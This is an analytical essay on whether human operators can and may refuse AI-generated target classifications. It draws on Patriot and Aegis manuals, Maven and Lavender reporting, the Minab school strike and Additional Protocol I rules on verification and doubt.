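# The human right to refuse in AI-enabled weapons targeting

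## What does it mean to consent to, or refuse, a machine's target classification?

Armed forces now use software to sort much of what their sensors pick up. The software gives each object or person it detects a label, or classification, such as hostile aircraft, civilian vehicle or suspected fighter. A target that the software or an analyst then puts forward for attack is called a nomination, and a human operator usually has to decide whether the strike goes ahead. A right to refuse would give this operator a recognised power to withhold approval when the label conflicts with what they see, and protect them from punishment for using it in good faith.

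Two kinds of technology raise the question. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not fire. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compared the two for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. They note that states have argued about autonomous weapons for years at the United Nations in Geneva, while interest in decision support grew largely out of reports of its use by Israel in Gaza and in the Russia–Ukraine war. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to lethal action, whereas one by decision-support software does harm only if a person acts on it, so a person who refuses to act on it can prevent a mistaken strike.

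A conflict between the computer's label and the operator's judgment can look ordinary. Patriot is a ground-based missile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, operated by 18 countries according to *Patriot*, a profile from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Its crew sits in a truck-mounted shelter and watches symbols and tables on two consoles. Suppose the computer has labelled an approaching aircraft hostile, and the aircraft then answers a radio challenge with a valid Mode 3 code, which both military and civilian aircraft give to air traffic control. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), an early crew manual, the officer in charge may have to override the computer and mark the aircraft as a friend. If the officer hesitates, what happens next depends on a setting that somebody chose beforehand.

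### Where a human can say no

Targeting begins well before an operator sees a classification on a screen. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published military doctrines into four phases. Commanders set goals; staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack; forces carry out the mission; and analysts assess the result. Force is used in the third phase, but the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, while decision-support software is used throughout the cycle, so an analyst who removes a name from a list days before an attack is also refusing a machine's classification. The analyst has more time than the operator at the console, but older information.

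The Patriot manual gives an unusually full public account of the third phase. The equipment has changed much since 1987, so the manual's details are best read as a worked example of how such a sequence runs, not as a description of today's consoles.

The radar first detects an aircraft and begins to track it. The operator can refuse by pressing a switch to drop the track, which makes the battery discard its data on the aircraft. This refusal is weak because, if the radar is still searching that part of the sky, it will probably find the aircraft again and resume tracking.

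The computer then classifies the track by keeping score. It adds points when the track behaves like a friend and subtracts them when it behaves like an enemy, based on location, speed, replies to radio challenges and any jamming. An aircraft gains points inside a safe-passage corridor and loses them in a prohibited zone. The Army fixed the point values but supplied three sets of them, for peacetime, heightened alert and war, so the computer can classify the same aircraft on the same path differently depending on which set is in force. It recalculates the score every few seconds. The possible results are hostile, unknown and four grades of friend.

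An operator who disagrees can change the label, and a manual label overrides the computer's, with two exceptions. First, a track that returns a valid Mode 4 reply, a coded military response, automatically becomes a "true friend". The second exception matters more to an operator in doubt. If the operator marks a track as unknown while the computer is assigning identities automatically, the system treats this as a reset, and the computer works out a new label from the same scoring rules. The new label may well be hostile again. An operator who is sure that the aircraft is friendly can therefore make a lasting change, but one who only suspects that the computer is wrong, which is surely more common, has very little lasting effect.

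The battalion can overrule a battery's identification of a track. If two units disagree about a track's identity and the computers cannot resolve it, an officer at the battalion's command post decides which label is correct and directs the other units to change theirs.

Before a track becomes a nomination, the computer checks whether the crew's current orders allow an attack on it. Higher command sets a weapons control status for the whole area or for particular volumes of airspace. The table gives the U.S. Army manual's rules for automatic engagement.

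| Label | Weapons free | Weapons tight | Weapons hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any grade of friend | No | No | No |
| Unknown | Yes | No | No |
| Hostile | Yes | Yes | No |

If nobody selects a status, the system defaults to weapons tight, under which it can still attack hostile tracks automatically. Commanders can refuse automatic attacks in advance by placing a refuelling area or patrol route under weapons hold, without knowing which aircraft will fly there. A crew can still fire manually at a hostile track in a weapons-hold area. To fire at a track labelled friend, a crew must first relabel it hostile.

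Tracks that pass this check go through a threat assessment, and the computer ranks the survivors in a queue. Here the clock becomes explicit. For each target the computer works out how long the crew can wait:

*time left to launch = time until the aircraft reaches the defended place − flight time of the missile*

If an aircraft is 90 seconds from an airfield and a missile needs 35 seconds to meet it, the crew has 55 seconds left to fire. At zero, a missile launched at once would only just meet the aircraft at the airfield's edge. Below zero, the aircraft could reach the airfield first. An alert appears at the battalion when the time left first drops under ten seconds. The Army told crews to fire after an intercept with a high chance of success becomes possible and before the time left runs out, so the crew must do any checking between those two points. The calculation assumes that the aircraft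 will turn to attack, so a lost airliner would produce the same countdown as a bomber.

After approval and launch, the crew has one more way to refuse. Switching off the radar's transmissions destroys any missiles in flight, but it also stops the battery's search and tracking, so the crew loses every other target.

### Consent and veto

To judge whether a human controls an attack, it is more useful to ask what happens if they do nothing than whether they have a button to press. If the system requires consent, it may not attack until a human approves, whereas if the human has a veto, the attack goes ahead unless they stop it.

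In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats, and an operator must press the ENGAGE switch for each one. In automatic mode, the computer works through the same queue and launches by itself, while the operators mostly monitor. If an unsure operator does nothing, the attack is prevented in semi-automatic mode but goes ahead in automatic mode. The crew selects the mode according to the unit's standing procedures, so the operator who has doubts may have had no say in whether doing nothing stops the attack. Another Army manual, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), describes the same choice and adds that the operator can override any automatic decision to engage. The usefulness of this veto depends on how many seconds the operator has to use it.

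Strike aircraft offer the most physical form of consent. To drop a bomb with the help of the aircraft's computer, the pilot presses and holds the release button, which allows the computer to release the weapon once the aircraft reaches the right point. If the pilot lets go too early, the bomb stays on the rack. Many modern weapons also need a separate electrical signal from the aircraft, called release consent, before they will accept safety-critical commands. The details vary between aircraft, but the pilot typically sees steering cues and a countdown, perhaps with a camera image of the target, and can reconsider in the seconds between pressing the button and release. Often a person chose the target, so there is no machine classification to change, but the pilot can still move the aim point or withhold the weapon. This design helps a pilot who has doubts, because consent must continue until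 release and the pilot can withdraw it by letting go of the button.

The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, as automated from detection to kill, with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. Operators see those targets as symbols on displays, with data such as course, speed and height. Much of the system's behaviour comes from doctrine statements, which are rules the crew enters beforehand for what the computer does when a track meets certain conditions. In manual mode, people direct each engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the computer carries out part of the sequence and a person still orders the launch. In automatic mode, the ship fires at tracks that meet the conditions unless someone intervenes. A fire-inhibit switch blocks firing in any mode.

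An Aegis operator can withhold fire or change a track's identity, but changing the identity stops an automatic launch only if identity is among the conditions in the doctrine statement. If the only conditions are speed, height and direction, relabelling the track has no effect on the launch. The operator also has little time to act, since a missile that comes over the horizon 25 kilometres away at 300 metres a second will arrive in about 83 seconds. The crew that wrote the rule a day earlier had far longer to consider it, so on a ship in automatic mode, much of the real consent is given before the missile appears.

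Other naval systems follow the same pattern. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat-system manuals, requires them to describe what a system can do in manual, semi-automatic or automatic operation. A Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes a separate Ship Self-Defense System that either shows operators a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons.

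The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines similar categories. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and engage targets itself, but its design lets operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. These categories correspond closely but not exactly to consent and veto, because the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The operator can therefore consent once to many separate strikes, provided the group is a particular one, such as a formation of enemy tanks, rather than all tanks of a given model.

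An operator's consent can also become outdated before the attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The operator approved an attack on a formation, and the definition leaves it unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

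What a weapon can do is separate from how its users operate it. The drone maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision, which would give the operator a veto. Yet Just Security reports that the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on whether to engage. On that account, design choices and operating procedures mean that a weapon that could work under a veto requires consent instead.

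American planning is moving in the opposite direction. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon approved revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 that foresees a shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. These statements can both be true, since the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present. But Patriot operators already have a monitoring role when the system is in automatic mode. If this change happens, an action that now requires persuading an operator would go ahead unless the operator objected in time.

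One weakness of consent is that people can give it without thinking. Blanchard and Bruun warn that users of decision-support software may come to approve its recommendations passively. They connect this with automation bias, in which people rely on a machine so much that they follow its wrong advice or miss what it fails to flag. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. A working right to refuse has to account for both errors, since an operator who overrules the machine's label may be wrong.

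### Four different acts

People use "refusal" for at least four things an operator might do, and they differ in what they cost and in whom they defy.

The mildest is to ask for a hold, a temporary stop while somebody checks a doubt. With a consent system, the operator gets a short hold simply by not pressing anything, and the price is time off the countdown. With a veto system, even a pause requires action. (The Army's "weapons hold" is something else, a standing restriction on firing in an area.)

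Declining to approve goes further, because the operator considers the nomination and withholds consent. But it does not correct the classification. On Patriot, an aircraft keeps its hostile label when an operator declines to fire. The battalion's computer automatically forwards targets to other batteries able to track them, and a crew there may fire. The aircraft is safer if somebody changes the label and the battalion accepts the change.

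Whether anyone can abort an attack already under way depends on the weapon. A Patriot crew can destroy its missiles in flight but blinds itself in doing so. According to Just Security, operators of early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone that destroys itself on impact, largely piloted it themselves but gave up control at the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could then carry on after losing their radio link. Once the link is lost, an operator cannot recall the drone, whatever they have since noticed. As partial protection against this, the Department of Defense asks for systems designed to end an engagement or obtain further operator input if they cannot complete it within the time and area their operators intended. The law of war also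 requires people to cancel certain attacks, which presupposes that the weapon can still be stopped.

Disobeying an order differs from the other three acts, which can all be part of an operator's ordinary job, because the operator goes against a superior as well as a machine. But the line between declining and disobeying may be thin. When a battalion wants a Patriot battery to fire in semi-automatic mode, an officer at the battalion presses a switch that triggers an alert on the battery's console. The battery operator acknowledges the alert and presses ENGAGE. An operator who holds back is exercising judgement if the alert conveys permission to fire, but disobeying if it conveys an order. The unit's rules have to specify which of these the alert conveys, because the switch itself does not show it.

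### Having the button and being free to use it

An operator's position depends on four separate things. A power is the practical ability to stop or withhold an attack, for example with a button that works in time. A permission means the rules allow the operator to use that power, and a duty means the rules require it. A protection means the operator will be safe from punishment afterwards.

The power to refuse, permission to refuse, a duty to refuse and protection for refusing do not always occur together. A pilot can always let go of the release button, whether or not orders allow it. The operator of a drone in its final dive may be permitted to abort but have no means of doing so. In the Patriot crew, the Army made refusal part of one person's job. The operator at one console starts and monitors engagements, and the operator at the other makes sure that the battery does not engage friendly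 aircraft. The second operator clearly has a duty, but the job description does not establish whether he is also protected if he blocks a launch and the aircraft turns out to be hostile.

American policy on autonomy deals mainly with the power to refuse and, to some extent, the duty to do so. A Department of Defense directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." US diplomats said in 2016 that this phrase was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the setting. Interfaces must show trained operators which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform, and must give them clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Operators must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. None of these requirements guarantees that an operator who withholds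 consent in good faith will escape punishment. The White House ordered a review of the directive in 2026, so the wording may change, but the current dispute is more about how to define autonomy than about how to treat operators.

A right to refuse requires the power to refuse, permission to do so and protection for doing so, but not a duty to refuse. A duty to stop applies when the facts meet some legal or military standard, and an operator who can show that they did has a strong defence. The case is harder when an operator has a reasonable doubt but cannot prove it in the 55 seconds available. Suppose this operator withholds fire, and the aircraft goes on to bomb the airfield. If protection covers only refusals that turn out to be correct, the operator bears the whole risk of being wrong and will usually find it safer to press the switch.

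## What does a reviewer of AI-generated targets see, and for how long?

A Patriot crew at least has its own radar, but people who review targets for a decision-support system often sit in a headquarters far from the target and get much of their information about it through the same software that proposed it. The public record of how this review works is fullest for two systems, the Maven Smart System, which American forces use, and Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza.

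### From detection to nomination in Maven

Maven is the name of both a Pentagon programme and a related software system. Project Maven, the programme, began in 2017 and develops computer vision algorithms that find and label objects in satellite pictures, video and radar data. The Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, is command software that combines such detections with other intelligence. Anthropic's chatbot Claude is one component of the Maven Smart System, according to Defense One (2026).

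The public account of Maven is much thinner than the old Patriot manual, and most of it comes from officials' talks and interviews. Officials describe roughly this sequence. An algorithm marks something in an image as a possible target, such as a rocket launcher. The software places the detection on a shared map of the battlefield, along with radar signals, drone pictures and electronic communications. It then moves the detection into what Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, calls a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. The detection is now a nomination. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that, according to Stanley, staff used to do this in eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand.

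According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Stanley told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven also picks the friendly unit best placed to strike and generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munition. A commander then approves or refuses, with advice from military lawyers.

The machine's share of this work seems to have grown quickly. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg for *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* that Maven helped to find potential targets but did not verify them, and that a person checked the result of every step that involved AI. Centcom had also tested software that recommended the order of attack and the best weapon, but it often did worse than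 people. Two years later, according to Stanley, Maven was recommending weapons in a real war. Reviewers who in 2024 mainly had to decide whether the object in a picture was a rocket launcher may in 2026 receive a finished plan for destroying it.

Formally, the decision belongs to the target engagement authority, the person empowered to approve a particular strike. The Pentagon told Lyngaas that responsibility rests with the human operator and the chain of command. The public accounts do not establish how many analysts examine a nomination before it reaches the commander, or whether the commander sees the original image or only a summary of it.

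Moore was confident in the human check because "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off." This is plausible for some mistakes. If the software has labelled a lorry as a launcher, an analyst with a clear picture can often tell. Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times. These figures may be out of date, and they measure only object recognition, so they don't cover mistakes about who uses a correctly identified building.

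The reviewer may at least know that a machine produced the intelligence. In 2025 Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took on Project Maven, said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated products. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports both this and his wish to use AI "for everything, not just targeting." If the agency does so, every product will carry the disclosure, and it will no longer help a reviewer decide which ones to doubt.

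### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known figure about Maven comes from a comparison with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the cell that handled urgent targets needed more than 2,000 people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), citing a 2024 work by Probasco, write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched that cell's performance with 20 people using Maven. Whitworth made the stronger claim that the team of 20 had outperformed the 2003 cell.

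Neither version comes with error rates, so the comparison is evidence only about speed. It also doesn't show what the other 1,980 people did. Some presumably moved data between systems, and that work is no loss. But some may have been a second or third person looking at a target, with a chance to notice that something was wrong.

Defenders of the technology reasonably reply that the older process wasted information. Joseph Votel, who led Centcom from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his command often left much of what it collected unexamined because it had too few analysts. Software that processes all of it could give a reviewer more grounds for refusing a strike, if someone configures it to look for them.

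In the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces used the time they saved mainly to strike more targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month. Stanley said in a sworn declaration that the US military used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Michael Kurilla, Centcom's previous commander, said the command had built a system that could attack over a thousand targets a day, with room for more, and that his successor, Brad Cooper, was using it against Iran.

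Officials insist that people stayed in charge. "AI is not making lethal decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee. Cooper said AI tools sift data in seconds so leaders can decide faster, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. These statements establish that the system required human consent, but not how much checking went into each approval.

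Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If he is right, refusing a target works against the system's main purpose.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

The most detailed testimony about a hurried review comes from Israel. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, software that gave people in Gaza a score for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At one stage it listed up to 37,000 people as suspected fighters. The officers said the army had manually checked a sample and knew that about 10% of the labels were wrong.

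One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and dealt with dozens a day. He called himself "a stamp of approval" with no added value as a human. According to the investigation, the army did not require reviewers to examine the raw intelligence behind the score, and they used those seconds mostly to check whether the person on the list was a man, since the armed groups had no women fighters. This check can catch only the mistake of listing a woman, so it would miss a male teacher whom the software had mistaken for a fighter.

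An error rate of 10% on a list of 37,000 means about 3,700 people were wrongly labelled. The army did not necessarily attack all of them, since being on the list was one step towards a strike.

The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said that it did not use AI to identify suspected fighters, that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently before an attack. The officers and the army disagree about both what the software did and how carefully people checked it. Outsiders cannot settle this because the records are secret and the officers are anonymous.

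Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 report by Dwoskin, write that early reports of reviewers having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders were willing to accept.

If the software scores everybody from 1 to 100 and a commander lowers the threshold from 90 to 70, the list grows by adding people whose identification is less certain. The reviewer sees only the names above the threshold and may not know that it has moved. Abraham's sources also described a list that grew and shrank with the definition of a fighter, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear. A low threshold and a quick review can occur together, and each makes the other worse, because a lower threshold sends reviewers more names and a higher share of doubtful ones.

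The dispute affects what a right to refuse could achieve. More time and a protected power to say no would help if the main problem was hurried reviewers. But if it was the bar for selecting targets, refusing one name would change little, because the same rule would keep producing others like it. Someone would need the standing to object to the bar itself.

### How much time a thousand nominations need

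Kurilla's figure of a thousand targets a day makes it possible to work out what a proper review would cost in staff:

*reviewer-hours per day = nominations per day × minutes per nomination ÷ 60*

| Time on each nomination | Reviewer-hours for 1,000 | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 4.2 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 21 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 62.5 |

At 20 seconds each, one person could review the day's 1,000 nominations within a single eight-hour shift. At ten minutes each, the same list would need 21 people. The team in the Maven comparison happens to be almost the same size. Its 20 people would have 9.6 minutes for each nomination, but only if they spent the whole shift reviewing and never stopped to plan a strike, brief a commander or take a break.

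The table understates the review time needed in some ways. It assumes one reviewer per nomination, and a second independent review would double every figure. A thousand strikes also require more than a thousand nominations if reviewers reject any. But the first day of the Iran war was exceptional. The 13,000 targets of the first month average roughly 430 a day. Reviewing those for ten minutes each would take about 72 hours, or nine shifts.

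Nine, 21 or even 63 reviewers are few compared with the 2,000 people in the 2003 cell, and a military that can afford a thousand munitions a day can afford them. So when a reviewer in a planned campaign gets only seconds per target, somebody has decided how many reviewers to assign and how fast to go. With the Patriot, by contrast, the speed of the aircraft sets the countdown.

Ten-minute reviews would be impractical at the rates Maven's promoters describe. Whitworth said the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, choosing and dismissing targets. Spending ten minutes on each would require 167 people working continuously. At 20 seconds each, six people would be enough.

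On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The law gives little guidance on how many minutes a review should take. Lyngaas notes that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but places no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI.

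### What the Minab reviewers could have checked

More time helps only if the reviewer has something to examine. On the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Other reports put the total at 175.

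The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside its perimeter. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to Centcom, still labelled the building as part of the base. According to Just Security, Centcom officers reportedly used that label to draw up the strike coordinates without checking it against current imagery.

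A reviewer who opened the target file would have found a building, a military label and a base next door, all consistent with one another. Even if the software had worked perfectly, the reviewer could have studied the file for an hour without finding a reason to object. If Maven drew on the same database, its agreement with the label added no evidence, because both came from the same entry.

The evidence against the label lay outside the file, and much of it was public:

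- Between 2013 and 2016 a barrier went up between the school and the base. Separate entrances followed by early 2016, according to the satellite analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
- An outdoor play area has been visible on Google Earth since 2017.
- The school had a sports field painted on the asphalt, walls in blue and pink, and a presence on the internet that went back years.
- An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019, but the note sat in a system that did not communicate with others, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder relays.

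Someone in the American system had, in effect, already disagreed with the classification, but the disagreement never reached the people preparing the strike. Ten minutes with a recent satellite image and a search engine would probably have raised a doubt, which more time with the file could not have done. Because a school does not move, someone could have made this check weeks before the war, without time pressure.

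When Lyngaas wrote, it was still unclear whether AI had played any role in the strike. American forces were using Maven widely in the campaign, and sources told Lyngaas that Claude had helped to flag potential targets. The wrong label was years old, so the mistake could have happened without an algorithm misreading an image. The public evidence does not establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target or raised its priority, whether a human verified the target, or how long they had to do so. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth about most of this in March 2026.

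Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published in the weeks after the attack, cites sources who blamed people and treats the early speculation about AI as wrong. The sources may well be right about where the bad data came from, but that does not establish how far staff relied on the software to catch an old label that nobody had rechecked. Gary Corn, a former legal counsel at the Pentagon, told Lyngaas that an inquiry would have to ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output built from it.

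The government was slow to answer even the simpler question of who fired. President Trump first said that Iran was responsible. Open-source investigators at Bellingcat then authenticated a video of a Tomahawk hitting next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have that missile, as ProPublica reports. More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released its findings, according to the Associated Press (2026). An official told the AP that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit.

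### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Months after the Minab strike, the government had not formally released its investigation. In an earlier case, the military says it cannot tell whether it used AI. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked militia targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that killed three US service members in Jordan. In al-Qaim, near the Syrian border, a missile destroyed a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian, and in January 2025 it sent his family a letter of condolence.

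Moore had told Bloomberg that machine learning helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 strikes that night. Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths in war, and The Independent therefore asked Centcom whether AI had contributed to this strike. A spokesperson first replied that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process," then said that Centcom had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

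Read strictly, the two replies don't contradict each other, because an investigator will find no indication of AI in a file that never records its use. But for the same reason, the first reply is very weak evidence that AI wasn't used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they have not explored the technology behind the choice of target, so it isn't surprising that this one doesn't either.

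The case is weaker than some headlines suggest. Moore's remark makes it likely that AI had some part in choosing the night's targets, but it does not show that AI chose this car or that anybody misidentified it. Al-Rawi was a bystander, and a strike on a correctly labelled vehicle can kill the person next to it. If that happened here, those responsible for the strike either failed to see who was nearby or judged the risk acceptable. An operator might have refused on either ground without disputing the machine's label.

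Centcom also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the collateral damage estimate, which predicts harm to civilians. In The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, concluded from Centcom's answers that the military was not keeping records that would let it trace the intelligence behind a strike back to its origin. If so, the military can check whether an analyst followed the procedure, but not whether the analyst was looking at a machine's suggestion or had any other source to compare it with. The disclosure that Whitworth's agency now puts on its AI products could fill part of this gap if someone copies it into the strike file and keeps the file.

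## What do rules of engagement and the law of war require when the operator sees something different?

Centcom was judging its analysts against a procedure when it said it had found no errors in their vetting before the al-Qaim strike. Rules of engagement and the law of war shape such procedures. In rules of engagement, a government or commander sets out when, where and against whom its forces may use force. The law of war binds the government itself, so rules of engagement cannot permit what the law forbids, though they are often stricter.

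### How rules of engagement reach the operator

Political leaders set the outline of the rules of engagement. In the United States, the president and the defence secretary approve standing rules and add further measures for a particular operation. In NATO, the member governments authorise the rules together in the North Atlantic Council, and each country can add limits of its own. Headquarters then pass the rules down. Commanders at each level can usually tighten them but need permission from above to loosen them.

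The rules of engagement given to a soldier may fit on a card, like the one American ground troops carried into Iraq in 2003. It required positive identification before they fired, defined as reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military target. Soldiers who lacked that certainty were to ask the next higher commander.

The standing American rules of engagement allow troops to attack people because of who they are or what they do. Higher authority can declare an enemy force hostile, and troops may then attack its members once they have identified them. Troops may attack anyone else only in response to a hostile act, meaning an attack or other use of force against them or those they protect, or hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, so troops must judge whether someone is showing hostile intent.

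The label "hostile" on a Patriot console comes from a points score. It may be good evidence that the aircraft belongs to a declared enemy or is about to attack, but someone still has to draw that conclusion.

Rules of engagement also set who holds target engagement authority. Commanders often reserve decisions on strikes with a high predicted civilian toll for a more senior officer. The decision may therefore be made by someone who does not see the target, instead of by the operator who does.

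These rules mostly permit force without requiring it, so a crew that may fire at a declared enemy can choose not to. Self-defence is an exception, because the American rules give a commander both the right and the obligation to defend the unit. A Patriot officer who withholds fire from an aircraft diving on the battery may be held accountable for that too.

A specific order to strike also removes the choice. In NATO's planned targeting, staff refine a list of candidate targets, and the joint force commander approves a prioritised version. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), this approval is a formal order to subordinate commands to engage the targets on the list. For targets that turn up during an operation, approval may be permission or an order, like the battalion's alert to a Patriot battery. A ground controller who tells a pilot "cleared hot" is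 giving permission.

Even an order to strike, however, depends on positive identification of the target, which NATO doctrine places just before the attack. A crew that cannot identify the target can report that this condition has not been met, without defying the order. This is probably the most room that existing procedure gives an operator with doubts, but little of it remains if the machine's label counts as the identification.

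### The duty to verify and the rule on doubt

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. An attacker may consider the danger to troops sent for a closer look, or other demands on reconnaissance aircraft.

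The diplomats who negotiated the Protocol rejected a stricter draft that would have required attackers to ensure they identified targets correctly. Britain thought such an absolute duty unrealistic. An army can therefore kill civilians by mistake without breaking this rule, provided it made a proper effort to identify its target. But a military that assigns one reviewer to a thousand nominations will struggle to argue that longer reviews were not feasible, at least in a planned campaign where it set the pace.

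The duty concerns the particular object under attack. Sari points out that knowing rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. International courts have taken the same view. After Yugoslav forces shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the tribunal trying General Pavle Strugar looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. It did not accept a bare claim that enemy troops might have been inside the walls.

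The duty to verify targets also continues after a commander approves a target list. The British military manual requires commanders to keep reviewing target lists as information changes. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, being on an approved list does not remove the need to verify a target, and Norway requires attackers to identify a person again if they lose sight of them. By this standard, an old label was not enough to verify the Minab school as a target, regardless of who had approved it.

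If attackers are unsure whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires them to treat the person as one. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, and names homes, places of worship and schools as examples. But the presumption applies only if someone has a doubt, and nothing in the Minab target file would have raised one.

The Protocol gives no figure for how much doubt is enough. Sari collects the standards set by states and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war.

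| Whose standard | What it demands |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary | More information even if the doubt is slight |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty that the target is military |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| United Kingdom | Benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief, not mere speculation |

Critics widely reject the ICRC's version as unworkable because intelligence in war is rarely complete. The American manual also says that being a man of military age does not by itself justify an attack. According to the Israeli officers, Lavender's reviewers mostly checked only whether the person on the list was a man. By the American standard, then, the whole case for attacking that person had to come from the machine's score and whatever it was based on.

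Sari, who teaches international law at the University of Exeter, thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold of certainty, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage at stake and the harm a misidentification would do. That seems right in principle, but an operator may know neither the advantage nor the harm, and so can't tell whether a given doubt is large enough to matter.

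### Who has to stop the attack

Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended, even after approval, if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An ICRC commentary on the 1973 draft explained that those who launch an attack needed duties of their own because earlier observations may turn out to be partly wrong and circumstances may have changed since the planning.

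The drafters wrote this clause in the passive voice and did not specify who must act. At the negotiations, Switzerland and Austria argued that the duties in this part of Article 57 could realistically concern only higher levels of command. Most states have since moved away from that view, and Switzerland withdrew its reservation in 2005. Under the British manual, anyone with any discretion in how an attack is carried out is responsible, from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative.

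When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it stated its understanding that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only to those who have the authority and the practical possibility to do so.

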